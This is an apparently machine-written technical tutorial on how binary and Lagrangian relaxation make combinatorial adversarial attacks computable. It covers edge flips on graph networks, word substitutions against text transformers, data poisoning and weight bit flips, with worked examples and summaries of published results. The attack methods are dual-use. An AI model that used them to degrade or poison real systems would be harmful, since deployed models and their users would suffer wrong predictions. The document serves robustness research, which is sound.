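# Lagrangian and binary relaxation in combinatorial attacks on machine learning models

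## What is a combinatorial attack, and why is it hard to compute?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change that makes a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard examples from image recognition, an attacker shifts every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Many other attacks can only make discrete changes, such as replacing a word in a sentence, adding or removing a link between two papers in a citation network, or adding or removing a training record. These attacks are combinatorial because the attacker chooses from a finite but very large set of such changes to an input, a dataset or a model.

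Researchers compute these attacks mainly to measure robustness. If the worst change within some limit does little harm, the model is robust to changes of that kind. A search that misses the worst change can make the model seem more robust than it is, but an exact search often takes too much computation. A common alternative is to solve an easier problem and convert its solution into a discrete attack. Binary relaxation lets yes-or-no choices take values in between. Lagrangian relaxation replaces a constraint, usually the limit on the size of the attack, with a penalty in the objective.

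### The general problem

Number the available elementary changes from 1 to $n$ and call each one a flip. A vector $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ describes an attack: $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker makes flip $i$ and 0 if not. Flip $i$ costs $c_i$, and the total cost may not exceed a budget $b$. The attack value $F(s)$ is whatever the attacker wants to make large. The problem is then

$$\max_{s}\; F(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i s_i \le b, \qquad s \in \{0,1\}^n.$$

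The attack value is typically the model's loss or the fall in its margin. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. Many papers minimise the margin instead of maximising its fall, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

Suppose an attacker can flip three features of a linear classifier's input and has a budget of 8 units. Flip A lowers the margin by 8 and uses 5 units, flip B lowers it by 7 and uses 4, and flip C lowers it by 5 and uses 3. The effects of the flips add up because a linear classifier sums the contributions of its features. With three flips, there are eight possible subsets.

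| Flips made | Attack value (fall in margin) | Cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A | 8 | 5 | yes |
| B | 7 | 4 | yes |
| C | 5 | 3 | yes |
| A, B | 15 | 9 | no |
| A, C | 13 | 8 | yes |
| B, C | 12 | 7 | yes |
| A, B, C | 20 | 12 | no |

The best allowed attack is A with C, which has a value of 13. Even here, an attacker who chooses by highest value per unit of budget misses it. B is worth 1.75 per unit, C about 1.67 and A 1.6, so the attacker takes B and C, for a total value of 12 with one unit of budget left over.

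### What a flip can be

In a graph, the natural thing to flip is an edge. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, attack models that classify each node of a network from its own features and those of its neighbours. They assign a variable $s$ to every pair of nodes. The original graph has a value $a$ for each pair, which is 1 if the pair has an edge and 0 if it does not. The attack changes this value to $a + (1-2a)s$, so $s = 1$ removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, write the same operation as an exclusive-or between two 0/1 matrices. The budget in *EvA* is a fraction of the edges that touch the nodes under attack, and an optional cap limits how much any node's number of edges can grow.

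*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) studies attacks that flip binary node features, such as whether a given word occurs in a document, and leave the edges unchanged. One budget limits the flips across the whole neighbourhood that influences a prediction, and another limits the flips at each node in it. The budgets have to count flips because, as the paper explains, the limits used in image attacks do not carry over to binary features. Those limits often let each entry change by less than 0.1, but flipping a binary feature changes it by 1.

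Word swaps add the constraint that each word can take at most one substitute. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives each word a short list of substitutes and lets the attacker replace at most $m$ words. In 0/1 form, there is one variable for each pairing of a word with a substitute, and at most one variable per word may equal 1. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) poses the same kind of problem under a "partition matroid" constraint, which limits how many items may come from each group. The number of combinations grows quickly. In an example from Lei and colleagues, an eight-word sentence about eating lunch in a cafe has two or three substitutes for six of its words, which makes 1,296 versions.

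Attacks on training data also fit this form. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, give every training point a whole-number weight, where 0 deletes the point, 1 keeps it, and a larger number repeats it that many times. The budget limits the total distance of the weights from 1, and a second limit caps the repetitions of any single point. These weights can be written as 0/1 variables, with one for deleting each point and one for each extra copy. The attacker wants to pull the statistician's conclusions towards a chosen target distribution, so $F$ is the negative of a distance to that target. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies the deletion-only version, which is to find the $k$ points whose removal changes the model most, and compares it to an adversarial example that acts at training time.

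Finally, an attack can flip bits in the model itself. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu et al., 2021) treats each stored bit of a weight as a binary variable and limits how many bits may differ from the original. Every flip counts equally toward this limit, but the effects vary widely. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by one quantization step, while flipping the highest changes it by 128 steps. The objective $F$ is a weighted sum of two terms, one for producing a wrong answer on a chosen input and one for keeping the answers on other inputs unchanged.

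### Fixed models and retrained models

When an attacker changes an input after training, the model's parameters stay put, and computing $F(s)$ takes one run of the model. The literature calls this evasion. A change to the training data does its harm only through the model that someone then trains on it. This is poisoning, and it has two levels:

$$\max_{s}\; F\big(s, \theta^*(s)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(s) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta; s).$$

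Here $L(\theta; s)$ is the training loss of parameters $\theta$ on the data after attack $s$, and $s$ must still be within the budget. The attacker chooses $s$ before training and has to anticipate the result.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) describes the two-level structure for a simple classifier. In the upper level, the attacker adds points with labels fixed in advance and chooses their features so that the retrained classifier does as badly as possible on the clean data. In the lower level, the defender trains on the clean and poisoned points together, with a penalty on large weights. The upper level omits this penalty because it is not part of the attacker's goal. The attack is not combinatorial, since the features vary continuously, but the paper shows how two levels can be reduced to one. Training a logistic regression is a convex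 problem, so a zero gradient identifies its solution, and the attacker can replace the lower level with that condition as a constraint in the upper problem.

This shortcut does not work for deep networks, because a zero gradient no longer guarantees a best fit. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes alternating between training the model to a local minimum of the inner problem and updating the poisoned data against the resulting model. It also covers approximations that avoid solving the inner problem explicitly. The same kind of flip can be used for evasion or poisoning. Xu and colleagues, for example, formulate their edge attack both ways, once against fixed weights and once against weights that adapt to reduce the attack's effect.

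Each evaluation of $F$ requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) notes that a brute-force search by an attacker who deletes a fixed share of a dataset requires one complete analysis for every subset of that size. For 1% of 1,000 points, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ analyses.

### Fixed budget or cheapest success

The general problem fixes the budget and asks for the most damage. The alternative fixes the damage and asks for the lowest cost:

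$$\min_{s}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{margin}(s) < 0, \qquad s \in \{0,1\}^n.$$

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, argue for this second form when the aim is to study individual nodes. Some nodes change class more easily than others, so a single budget is too small to attack some nodes successfully and larger than necessary for others. The smallest number of edge flips that changes a node's predicted class measures that node's robustness.

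The two forms can pick different attacks. Suppose the classifier with flips A, B and C starts with a margin of 10. With a budget of 8, the strongest attack is still A with C, which brings the margin down to −3. The successful attack that needs the smallest budget is B with C, which uses 7 and brings the margin down to −2. In principle, an attacker can find this second attack with the first form by raising the budget step by step until the best attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues consider running this search for each node too slow in practice. They also note that the second form, which minimises the budget needed for success, is harder to optimise directly because it puts the neural network inside a constraint.

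### How large the search is

Cora, a citation network often used as a test case, has 2,708 nodes and therefore $2708 \times 2707 / 2 = 3{,}665{,}278$ possible edge flips. *LiSA* (2025) lists 10,556 edges and an average degree of 3.90. Those figures agree only if each edge is listed twice, once in each direction, so the network has 5,278 distinct edges. Xu and colleagues allow their attacker to change 5% of the existing edges, or about 264.

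Because $k = 264$ is much smaller than $n = 3{,}665{,}278$, the number of ways to choose the flips is close to $n^k/k!$, which is roughly $10^{1732.9}/10^{526.3}$, or $4.6 \times 10^{1206}$. Attacks with fewer flips add almost nothing to this count. Even an attacker who wants to change the class of just one node, and may edit only five of that node's own possible links, faces about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ choices.

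A large space is not hopeless in itself. An image has a continuum of perturbations, and attackers search it by following the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in every pixel at once. On a discrete set there is no gradient to follow. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $s_i$ is the limit of

$$\frac{F(s + h e_i) - F(s)}{h}$$

as $h$ goes to zero, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. But $F$ has no value at $s + h e_i$ when $h$ is a small fraction, because the nearest other attack is a whole flip away.

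The attacker can still measure the effect of each whole flip separately. On Cora this takes more than 3.6 million evaluations for a single step, and the results do not reliably predict the effect of several flips together. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of edges where flipping both moves the loss in the opposite direction from flipping either one alone. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes similar interactions among training points, which can reinforce or mask each other's effects. Some attack values would have no useful gradient even if fractional flips made sense. For example, accuracy, the share of correct predictions, stays constant until a prediction changes and then jumps.

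### What NP-hardness implies

These problems are usually described formally as NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) explains that a problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If an algorithm solved one NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, then every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

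Lei and colleagues prove that the word-swap problem is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, by reduction from subset sum. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. It is also a special case of the problem in the example with A, B and C. If every flip's value equals its cost, deciding whether an attack can use up the budget exactly is subset sum. So when costs can differ, the general problem is NP-hard even for a linear classifier, where flips don't interact.

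NP-hardness describes the worst cases in a whole family of problems. It does not give a running time for Cora or any other particular instance, or show that every algorithm needs exponential time. When effects add up and costs are whole numbers, a table of the best value for each budget up to $b$ solves the problem in about $n \times b$ steps, which is quick if $b$ is small. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that general-purpose exact solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s and routinely handle large instances of NP-hard problems.

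The difficulty of label poisoning, where the attacker changes the labels of training points, depends on the details of the problem. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) seeks the fewest label changes after which a linear classifier that fits the altered data gives a test point the attacker's chosen label. Deciding whether that number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. Yet *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) solves a closely related problem by sorting. It considers a support vector machine, which separates two classes by as wide a gap as it can, with a setting that tightly caps the influence of each training point. The prediction then becomes a sum with one term per training label. Changing a label reverses the sign of its term, so the attacker starts with the terms that most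 support the current prediction and reverses them in order until the sum changes sign. Every change counts equally and the effects add, so no smaller set can work. *Finding Most Influential Sets* addresses cases where the effect of deleting a set of points is a ratio of two sums. It replaces the search over subsets with a search over a single number and returns the best set for that ratio.

### Relaxation

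Without such structure, an attacker usually settles for a good attack instead of the best one. The damage from any attack within the budget is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a stronger attack may exist. Vidal and Ferry stress that failing to find a successful attack in a robustness test therefore does not prove that none exists.

Relaxation supplies the ceiling. Write $S$ for the set of allowed attacks. A relaxation of the problem replaces $S$ with a larger set $T$ that contains it, and may also replace $F$ with another function $G$, provided that $G(s) \ge F(s)$ for every $s$ in $S$. The optimum can then only rise or stay where it was. If $s^*$ is the best allowed attack, it is still available in $T$, so

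$$\max_{s \in T} G(s) \;\ge\; G(s^*) \;\ge\; F(s^*) = \max_{s \in S} F(s).$$

In binary relaxation, $T$ contains fractional vectors as well as 0/1 vectors. In Lagrangian relaxation, $T$ also includes attacks that exceed the budget, and $G$ adds a term that is never negative for an attack within the budget. If the best point of $T$ lies in $S$, and $G$ equals $F$ there, that point also solves the original problem.

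The crudest relaxation of the three-flip example drops the budget. All three flips are then made, and the optimum rises from 13 to 20. This is a correct but loose upper bound. If a classifier's margin starts at 15, no allowed attack can succeed, because none lowers the margin by more than 13, but a bound of 20 is too loose to show this. The bound is also guaranteed only if the search finds the true optimum over $T$. If $G$ has many local peaks, a search that stops at one of them may report a value below the real worst case.

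## How do fractional flips let gradients search a discrete space?

With binary relaxation, an attacker can make a fifth of a flip. For a linear classifier this has a simple meaning: a fifth of a flip has a fifth of the effect and a fifth of the cost. In the example with flips A, B and C, the relaxed problem is

$$\max_{s}\; 8s_A + 7s_B + 5s_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 5s_A + 4s_B + 3s_C \le 8, \qquad 0 \le s_A, s_B, s_C \le 1.$$

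The attacker takes flips in order of value per unit of budget, highest first. B and C use 7 units, and the last unit covers a fifth of A. The solution is $s_A = 0.2$, $s_B = 1$, $s_C = 1$, with a value of $1.6 + 7 + 5 = 13.6$. This ordering missed the best discrete attack, but it solves the relaxed problem exactly because A adds less value per unit than B or C. The value of 13.6 is also a much tighter upper bound than the 20 that comes from dropping the budget, and it proves that no allowed attack succeeds when the margin starts at 15.

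In a neural network, the effects of flips don't just add up, so sorting them is no longer enough. But if the network can process fractional values, $F$ is also defined between the discrete attacks, so it usually has a gradient. The attacker can then use gradient ascent, much as in attacks on images.

### The projected gradient attack on graphs

Xu and colleagues developed the standard version of this search for graph structure. They attack a graph convolutional network, which computes new features for each node from a weighted sum of its neighbours' features and its own. The weights come from the adjacency matrix, which holds the value $a$ for each pair of nodes. The formula for a flipped entry, $a + (1-2a)s$, also works when $s$ is a fraction. With $s = 0.3$, an existing edge weakens to 0.7 and a missing edge appears with weight 0.3. The network only multiplies and adds these weights, so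 it can compute a prediction from fractional values.

Every flip costs 1, and the relaxed set is

$$T = \Big\{ s \in [0,1]^n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \le b \Big\}.$$

Each iteration of the attack takes a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $F$, from the current point $s$ to $a = s + \eta \nabla F(s)$. Here $a$ is a vector of proposed flips, not an adjacency entry. The step may leave $T$, so the attack then moves to the point of $T$ nearest to $a$. Xu and colleagues minimise, so they subtract the gradient. They run 200 iterations, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ at iteration $t$.

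They try two attack values. One is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. The other sums the drop in each node's margin, but stops counting a node's further drop once that node is wrong by a chosen amount.

One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every possible flip, so the attacker no longer has to evaluate each flip separately. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and may be a poor estimate of the effect of a whole flip. The attacker computes later gradients with the earlier partial flips in place, so the search can respond to some interactions between edges.

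### Projection onto the budget

The projection is a small optimisation problem of its own: find the $s$ in $T$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (s_i - a_i)^2$. To solve it, charge a price $\mu \ge 0$ for every unit of budget. The entries then separate, and each one minimises $\frac{1}{2}(s_i - a_i)^2 + \mu s_i$ between 0 and 1. The answer is to subtract $\mu$ and clip:

$$s_i = \min\{1, \max\{0,\; a_i - \mu\}\}.$$

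If clipping $a$ alone satisfies the budget, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise $\mu$ is the positive number that makes the entries add up to exactly $b$.

Suppose a gradient step gives $a = (1.3,\, 0.8,\, 0.5,\, -0.2)$ and the budget is 2 flips. Clipping gives $(1,\, 0.8,\, 0.5,\, 0)$, which adds up to 2.3, so the total has to fall by 0.3. A small $\mu$ leaves the first entry at 1, because $1.3 - \mu$ stays above 1, so the second and third entries must each fall by 0.15. That makes $\mu = 0.15$, and the projection is $(1,\, 0.65,\, 0.35,\, 0)$.

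With millions of entries, the attacker finds $\mu$ by bisection. The total can only fall as $\mu$ rises, so testing the midpoint of an interval shows which half contains the answer. Xu and colleagues start with the interval from the smallest entry minus 1, where every entry clips to 1, to the largest entry, where every entry clips to 0. In the example, this is −1.2 to 1.3. The midpoint, 0.05, gives a total of 2.2, which is too high, so $\mu$ must be larger. The next midpoint, 0.675, gives 0.75, which is too low, so $\mu$ must be smaller. Twelve halvings locate $\mu$ to within 0.001.

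When flips have different costs, the same argument gives $a_i - \mu c_i$ in place of $a_i - \mu$. In the three-flip example, starting with no flips and taking a step of size 0.2 gives $(1.6,\, 1.4,\, 1.0)$. Projecting with $\mu = 0.172$ gives $(0.74,\, 0.712,\, 0.484)$, which uses all 8 units and has a value of 13.32. Further steps shift budget from A to B and C until the search settles at $(0.2,\, 1,\, 1)$.

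Some attacks avoid clipping. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) writes each edge value as the sigmoid of an unrestricted number. The sigmoid is a smooth function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The attack updates the unrestricted numbers and imposes the discrete constraints only at the end. The paper explains that rounding after every step can erase progress, as when an update raises an edge value from 0 to 0.2 and rounding returns it to 0. Xu and colleagues' projection is less prone to this problem because it keeps fractional values, though a large $\mu$ can still cut a small entry to 0.

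The constraints can also be more elaborate than a single budget. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attacks graphs with several types of edge and pairs every deletion with an addition of the same type, so that the target node keeps its number of edges of each type. It still uses fractional flips and projected gradient ascent, and enforces the pairing along with the bounds and the budget. It has no access to the target model, so it takes the gradients from a substitute trained on the edges the attacker can observe.

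### Results on Cora and Citeseer

Xu and colleagues compare their attack with two simpler ones on Cora and Citeseer, another citation network. One also uses gradients but selects flips greedily. The other, DICE, deletes edges within a class and adds edges between classes. The budget is 5% of the edges, and the attacked model's weights stay fixed.

| Attack | Misclassified on Cora (%) | Misclassified on Citeseer (%) |
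|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| Projected gradient, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| Projected gradient, margin | 27.8 | 37.1 |

On Cora, the greedy attack raises the error rate by 7.0 percentage points and the better gradient attack raises it by 9.8. On Citeseer, the increases are 5.7 and 8.2 points. The gradient results are for discrete attacks that Xu and colleagues sampled from the fractional solutions. All figures are averages over five splits of the data, with 1,000 test nodes each, and the standard deviations are at most 0.5 points.

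The advantage is less clear when the network can retrain. Here, Xu and colleagues alternate between updating the weights to resist the attack and updating the flips. The better of their two attacks reaches 30.8% on Cora and 39.6% on Citeseer, against 29.6% and 39.7% for Meta-Self, an earlier attack that takes gradients through the training process. Xu and colleagues warn that this comparison is not quite fair, because the retrained weights may themselves be poor and add to the errors.

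### Edge weights and flip probabilities

A fractional flip of 0.3 has two possible meanings. On the weight reading, the model receives an edge with 30% of a flip applied to it. On the probability reading, the attacker makes the whole flip with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and cares about the average result:

$$\bar F(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(u)\big], \qquad u_i = 1 \text{ with probability } s_i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

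For a linear $F$ the two readings agree, so the relaxed solution of the three-flip example has value 13.6 under both. They can differ when flips interact. For example, if two flips only work together, $F$ could be $F(s) = \max(0,\, s_1 + s_2 - 1)$, which is 1 if the attacker makes both flips and 0 for every other discrete attack. At $(0.5,\, 0.5)$, the formula gives 0. But if the attacker makes each flip independently with probability 0.5, both happen a quarter of the time, and the expected value of $F$ is 0.25.

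The gradients differ too. At $(0.4,\, 0.4)$, $F$ is 0 and flat, so a search that uses the weight reading has no direction to follow. The expected value there is $s_1 s_2 = 0.16$, and it rises at a rate of 0.4 in each variable. At $(0,\, 0)$, where a search might well start, both are flat. The weight reading can also overestimate the expected value. If either flip alone has the full effect, so that $F(s) = \min(1,\, s_1 + s_2)$, the weight reading gives 1 at $(0.5,\, 0.5)$, while the expected value is 0.75.

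Papers often describe fractional flips as probabilities but use them as weights. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) defines each entry as the probability of a flip, but its algorithm adds the entry to the edge weight or subtracts it. Papers use weights because an exact expectation over $n$ flips has $2^n$ terms and an estimate requires many random graphs, while using weights requires only one forward and one backward pass.

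*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) uses probabilities to build an average graph. Its attack redirects each existing edge with some probability and uses a second set of probabilities to choose the new endpoint. If an edge moves with probability 0.4 and a certain node is then chosen with probability 0.5, the relaxed graph gives the old endpoint a weight of 0.6 and that node a weight of 0.2. The relaxed graph is the expected structure of the attacked graph, but the model's loss on it generally differs from the expected loss, for the same reason that 0 differed from 0.25 in the earlier example.

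In *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat fractional flips more directly as probabilities. They assign every possible edge an unnormalised probability, draw a sparse random graph at each iteration, and use the gradient on that graph to update the probabilities. They apply the budget only at the end, when they sample the allowed number of flips. They use sparse graphs partly because a full matrix of small weights would connect every node to every other. The network would then average over so many neighbours that the nodes' features would become too similar, and the computation would grow quickly. But sampling also introduces error. One term in their convergence bound shrinks with the number of iterations, while another depends on the average sampling error and remains.

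### Large graphs

As a graph grows, storing a variable for every pair of nodes soon takes too much memory. According to Geisler and colleagues, an attack that does this needs around 20 GB for PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes. For Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, the full adjacency matrix alone would take about 24 terabytes, while a list of the existing edges fits in 2.5 GB.

The attack optimises only a small block of variables at a time. It draws $b'$ possible flips at random and starts them all at 0. It computes gradients for these flips only, takes a step and projects onto the budget. It then discards the flips that ended at 0 and draws random replacements. If more than half of the flips are above 0, it also discards those with the smallest values, so that at least half of the block is always new. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing replacements and refines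 the flips that remain. The memory it needs, beyond that used by the network, grows with $b'$ instead of the square of the number of nodes.

This works because a good attack within a small budget leaves nearly all variables at 0. Even so, most of the roughly $3 \times 10^{12}$ possible flips in Products never enter a block. Geisler and colleagues find that a wide range of block sizes work about equally well on small graphs. Block size matters more on larger graphs, where running the attack for longer can make up for a small block. On Cora ML, a relative of Cora, a network classifies 82.7% of nodes correctly before the attack. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the full projected gradient attack lowers this to 66.2% and the block version lowers it to 64.5%, so saving memory does not weaken the attack there. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges lowers accuracy below 60%.

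In the same Cora ML test, a version that flips the entries with the largest gradients, without using fractional values, lowers accuracy further, to 62.2%. Projected gradients outperform greedy search in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but this result shows that they do not always do so.

The choice of attack value may explain part of the difference. When the goal is to lower accuracy over a whole graph, making a wrong prediction more wrong doesn't help, but it still increases cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues found that attacks using cross-entropy use much of their budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies. Counting only the correctly classified nodes fixes this for greedy attacks and gives them large gains, but it hardly helps projected gradients. A misclassified node no longer contributes to the gradient, and the next projection tends to shrink the flips that caused the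 error. The node can then become correctly classified again, and the search oscillates. For projected gradients, they instead use the hyperbolic tangent of the negative margin, which is steepest at zero margin and levels off on both sides. This concentrates the budget on nodes near the decision boundary while still rewarding flips that push them safely past it.

### Models that cannot take fractional edges

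Fractional edges need no special treatment in a graph convolutional network, but they are harder to handle in a graph transformer. There, every node can draw on information from every other, and the graph often enters the model through quantities computed from its edges, such as a node's number of neighbours or the length of the shortest path between two nodes. Graphormer, for example, stores one learned vector for nodes with 2 neighbours and another for nodes with 3, but none for a node with 2.3.

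In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), Foth, Gosch and colleagues build substitute models that accept fractional edges. Each substitute must give the same predictions as the original model on every discrete graph, change continuously between discrete graphs with a gradient almost everywhere, and add little computation. Several substitutes can meet these conditions and still differ on graphs with fractional edges, so the attacker has to choose one.

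Foth and colleagues handle fractional neighbour counts in Graphormer by interpolating between the vectors for the nearest whole numbers. A node with 2.3 neighbours gets 0.7 of the vector for 2 and 0.3 of the vector for 3. For path lengths, they give an edge of weight $w$ the length $1/w$, so a full edge has length 1, an edge of weight 0.1 has length 10, and a missing edge is infinitely long. A new edge with a low weight therefore barely changes the shortest paths until the attack increases its weight. Path lengths also become fractional, and they interpolate these in the same way.

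The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) has one attention rule for pairs of nodes joined by an edge and another for pairs without an edge. Each rule gives a pair a score $w_{ij}$ and attention in proportion to $e^{w_{ij}}$. Foth and colleagues apply both rules to every pair but add $\log p_{ij}$ to the score, where $p_{ij}$ is the edge weight for the first rule and 1 minus the edge weight for the second. Since $e^{w + \log p} = p\,e^{w}$, an edge of weight 0.3 multiplies the pair's $e^{w}$ by 0.3 under the first rule and by 0.7 under the second.

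SAN also uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Their gradients are unreliable because their signs are arbitrary and they become unstable when two eigenvalues are close together. Foth and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation of how a small change to the graph alters the eigenvectors.

The substitutes made strong attacks possible on most of the models. On Reddit Threads, where the task is to recognise discussions from the pattern of replies, the gradient attacks did far more damage than random search with the same number of model evaluations. The exception was SAN, where attacks transferred from an ordinary graph convolutional network worked better than attacks through SAN's own relaxation. Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector approximation may add noise to the gradients, or that the relaxed problem may be harder to optimise. If they had tried only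 the gradient attack designed for SAN, it would have looked more robust than it is.

### Replacing the flips with a ball

A coarser relaxation drops binary relaxation's limit on each flip and bounds only the overall size of the change. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) does this for flips of binary node features. Let $\Delta X$ be the matrix of changes, with one row per node and one column per feature. Each flip contributes an entry of 1 or −1, so the sum of the squared entries equals the number of flips. The relaxation allows every real matrix whose squared entries sum to at most the budget $\gamma$. These matrices form a ball that contains all the discrete attacks and all the fractional attacks of binary relaxation.

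The ball also contains many other points, so the bound can be far looser. Suppose a linear score adds up 100 features, all currently 0, and the budget is 4 flips. The best discrete attack raises the score by 4, and binary relaxation also gives 4. Within the ball, the attacker can raise every feature by 0.2, since $100 \times 0.2^2 = 4$, which raises the score by 20.

The relaxed problem can have an exact solution by formula, which makes a gradient search unnecessary. Mafi and colleagues also remove the network's ReLUs, the steps that replace negative numbers with 0. A change $\Delta X$ in the node features then changes the output of an $L$-layer network by $\hat A^L \Delta X W$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $W$ is the product of the layers' weights. Multiplying by $\hat A^L$ never lengthens a vector, and multiplying by $W$ scales its length by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$,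 where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. If the squared size of $\Delta X$ is at most $\gamma$, the squared change in the output is therefore at most $\lambda_1\gamma$. An attack reaches this limit if it changes all nodes in the feature direction that $W$ amplifies most, by amounts proportional to the square root of each node's number of neighbours plus one.

The optimum is an upper bound on the damage to the simplified network, which has no ReLUs. Mafi and colleagues state that it also bounds the damage to the original network, but this does not hold in general. A counterexample is a single node with one feature $x$ and two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which the output layer adds together. The output is $|x|, so flipping $x$ from 0 to 1 changes it by 1. Without the ReLUs, the two units cancel and the formula gives a bound of 0. For the original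 network, the formula is therefore a heuristic for choosing flips.

This heuristic is fast. For attacks on single nodes, Mafi and colleagues derive a similar formula and convert its solution into whole flips. With five flips of the target node's own features on Cora, their attack succeeds on 23.0% of targets and takes about 5 milliseconds per target. Nettack, an established attack on graph networks, succeeds on 19.5% and takes 352 milliseconds. The test did not include projected gradients on binary relaxation, so it doesn't show how much the coarser set weakens the attack.

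### Choosing among many words

A word swap has to settle on a single candidate, so exactly one of the word's variables $u_1, \dots, u_m$ equals 1. Relaxing them gives

$$u_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j = 1.$$

These points form the probability simplex. With three candidate words, it is a triangle with one word at each corner, and a point such as $(0.7,\, 0.3,\, 0)$ is a mixture of the first two. Text models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. A model can therefore process a mixture by taking the weighted average of its words' embeddings, even though the result usually matches no single word's embedding.

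*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) combines this with a budget for attacks on text classifiers. One set of variables, each between 0 and 1, selects which positions to change, and their sum may not exceed the number of replacements allowed, as with edge flips. At every position, a point on a simplex selects the substitute. Projection onto the simplex again subtracts a number $\mu$ from each coordinate and clips at 0, but $\mu$ can be negative because the coordinates must sum to exactly 1. For example, $(0.9,\, 0.5,\, -0.1)$ projects to $(0.7,\, 0.3,\, 0)$ with $\mu = 0.2$. *TextGrad* evaluates the loss on discrete sentences sampled from these variables, so that the search uses the loss on text the classifier could receive.

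An attacker can also avoid the projection. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) searches all mixtures of a word's permitted substitutes and optimises unrestricted numbers that determine the mixing weights. The usual way to do this is the softmax, which turns numbers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ into weights

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{\theta_k}}.$$

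Softmax weights are all positive and add up to 1. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses plain softmax mixtures because it needs only a model's derivatives at a given text and draws no samples.

The probability reading treats $\pi$ as the chances of picking each word, and the attacker then wants a high expected loss over the random sentences. A random pick blocks the gradient, however, because a small change in $\theta$ usually leaves the chosen word the same and occasionally replaces it with another. The Gumbel-softmax gets around this by separating the randomness from $\theta$. Draw a number $g_j = -\log(-\log r_j)$ for each word, where $r_j$ is uniform between 0 and 1. If the attacker picks the word with the largest $\theta_j + g_j$, each word comes up with exactly its probability $\pi_j$. The Gumbel-softmax replaces this pick with a softmax:

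$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{e^{(\theta_j + g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(\theta_k + g_k)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the sample is to a single word. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.4 and −0.3. Adding these to the logarithms of the probabilities gives −0.31, 0.20 and −2.60, so the second word has the largest value. At $\tau = 1$ the sample is the mixture $(0.36,\, 0.60,\, 0.04)$, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is $(0.006,\, 0.994,\, 0.000)$. If the random numbers are held fixed, the sample varies smoothly with $\theta$ and has a gradient. The method averages over random draws, as the probability interpretation requires, but each draw is still a mixture of words.

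Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, had already proposed a learned attack of this family for text classifiers, along with a slower greedy one. The greedy attack reduced a character-based classifier to random guessing by changing five characters. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, then used Gumbel-softmax samples to optimise the word probabilities directly for each text. Their attack, GBDA, penalises text that is unnatural or differs in meaning from the original, and it sets no fixed limit on the number of replacements.

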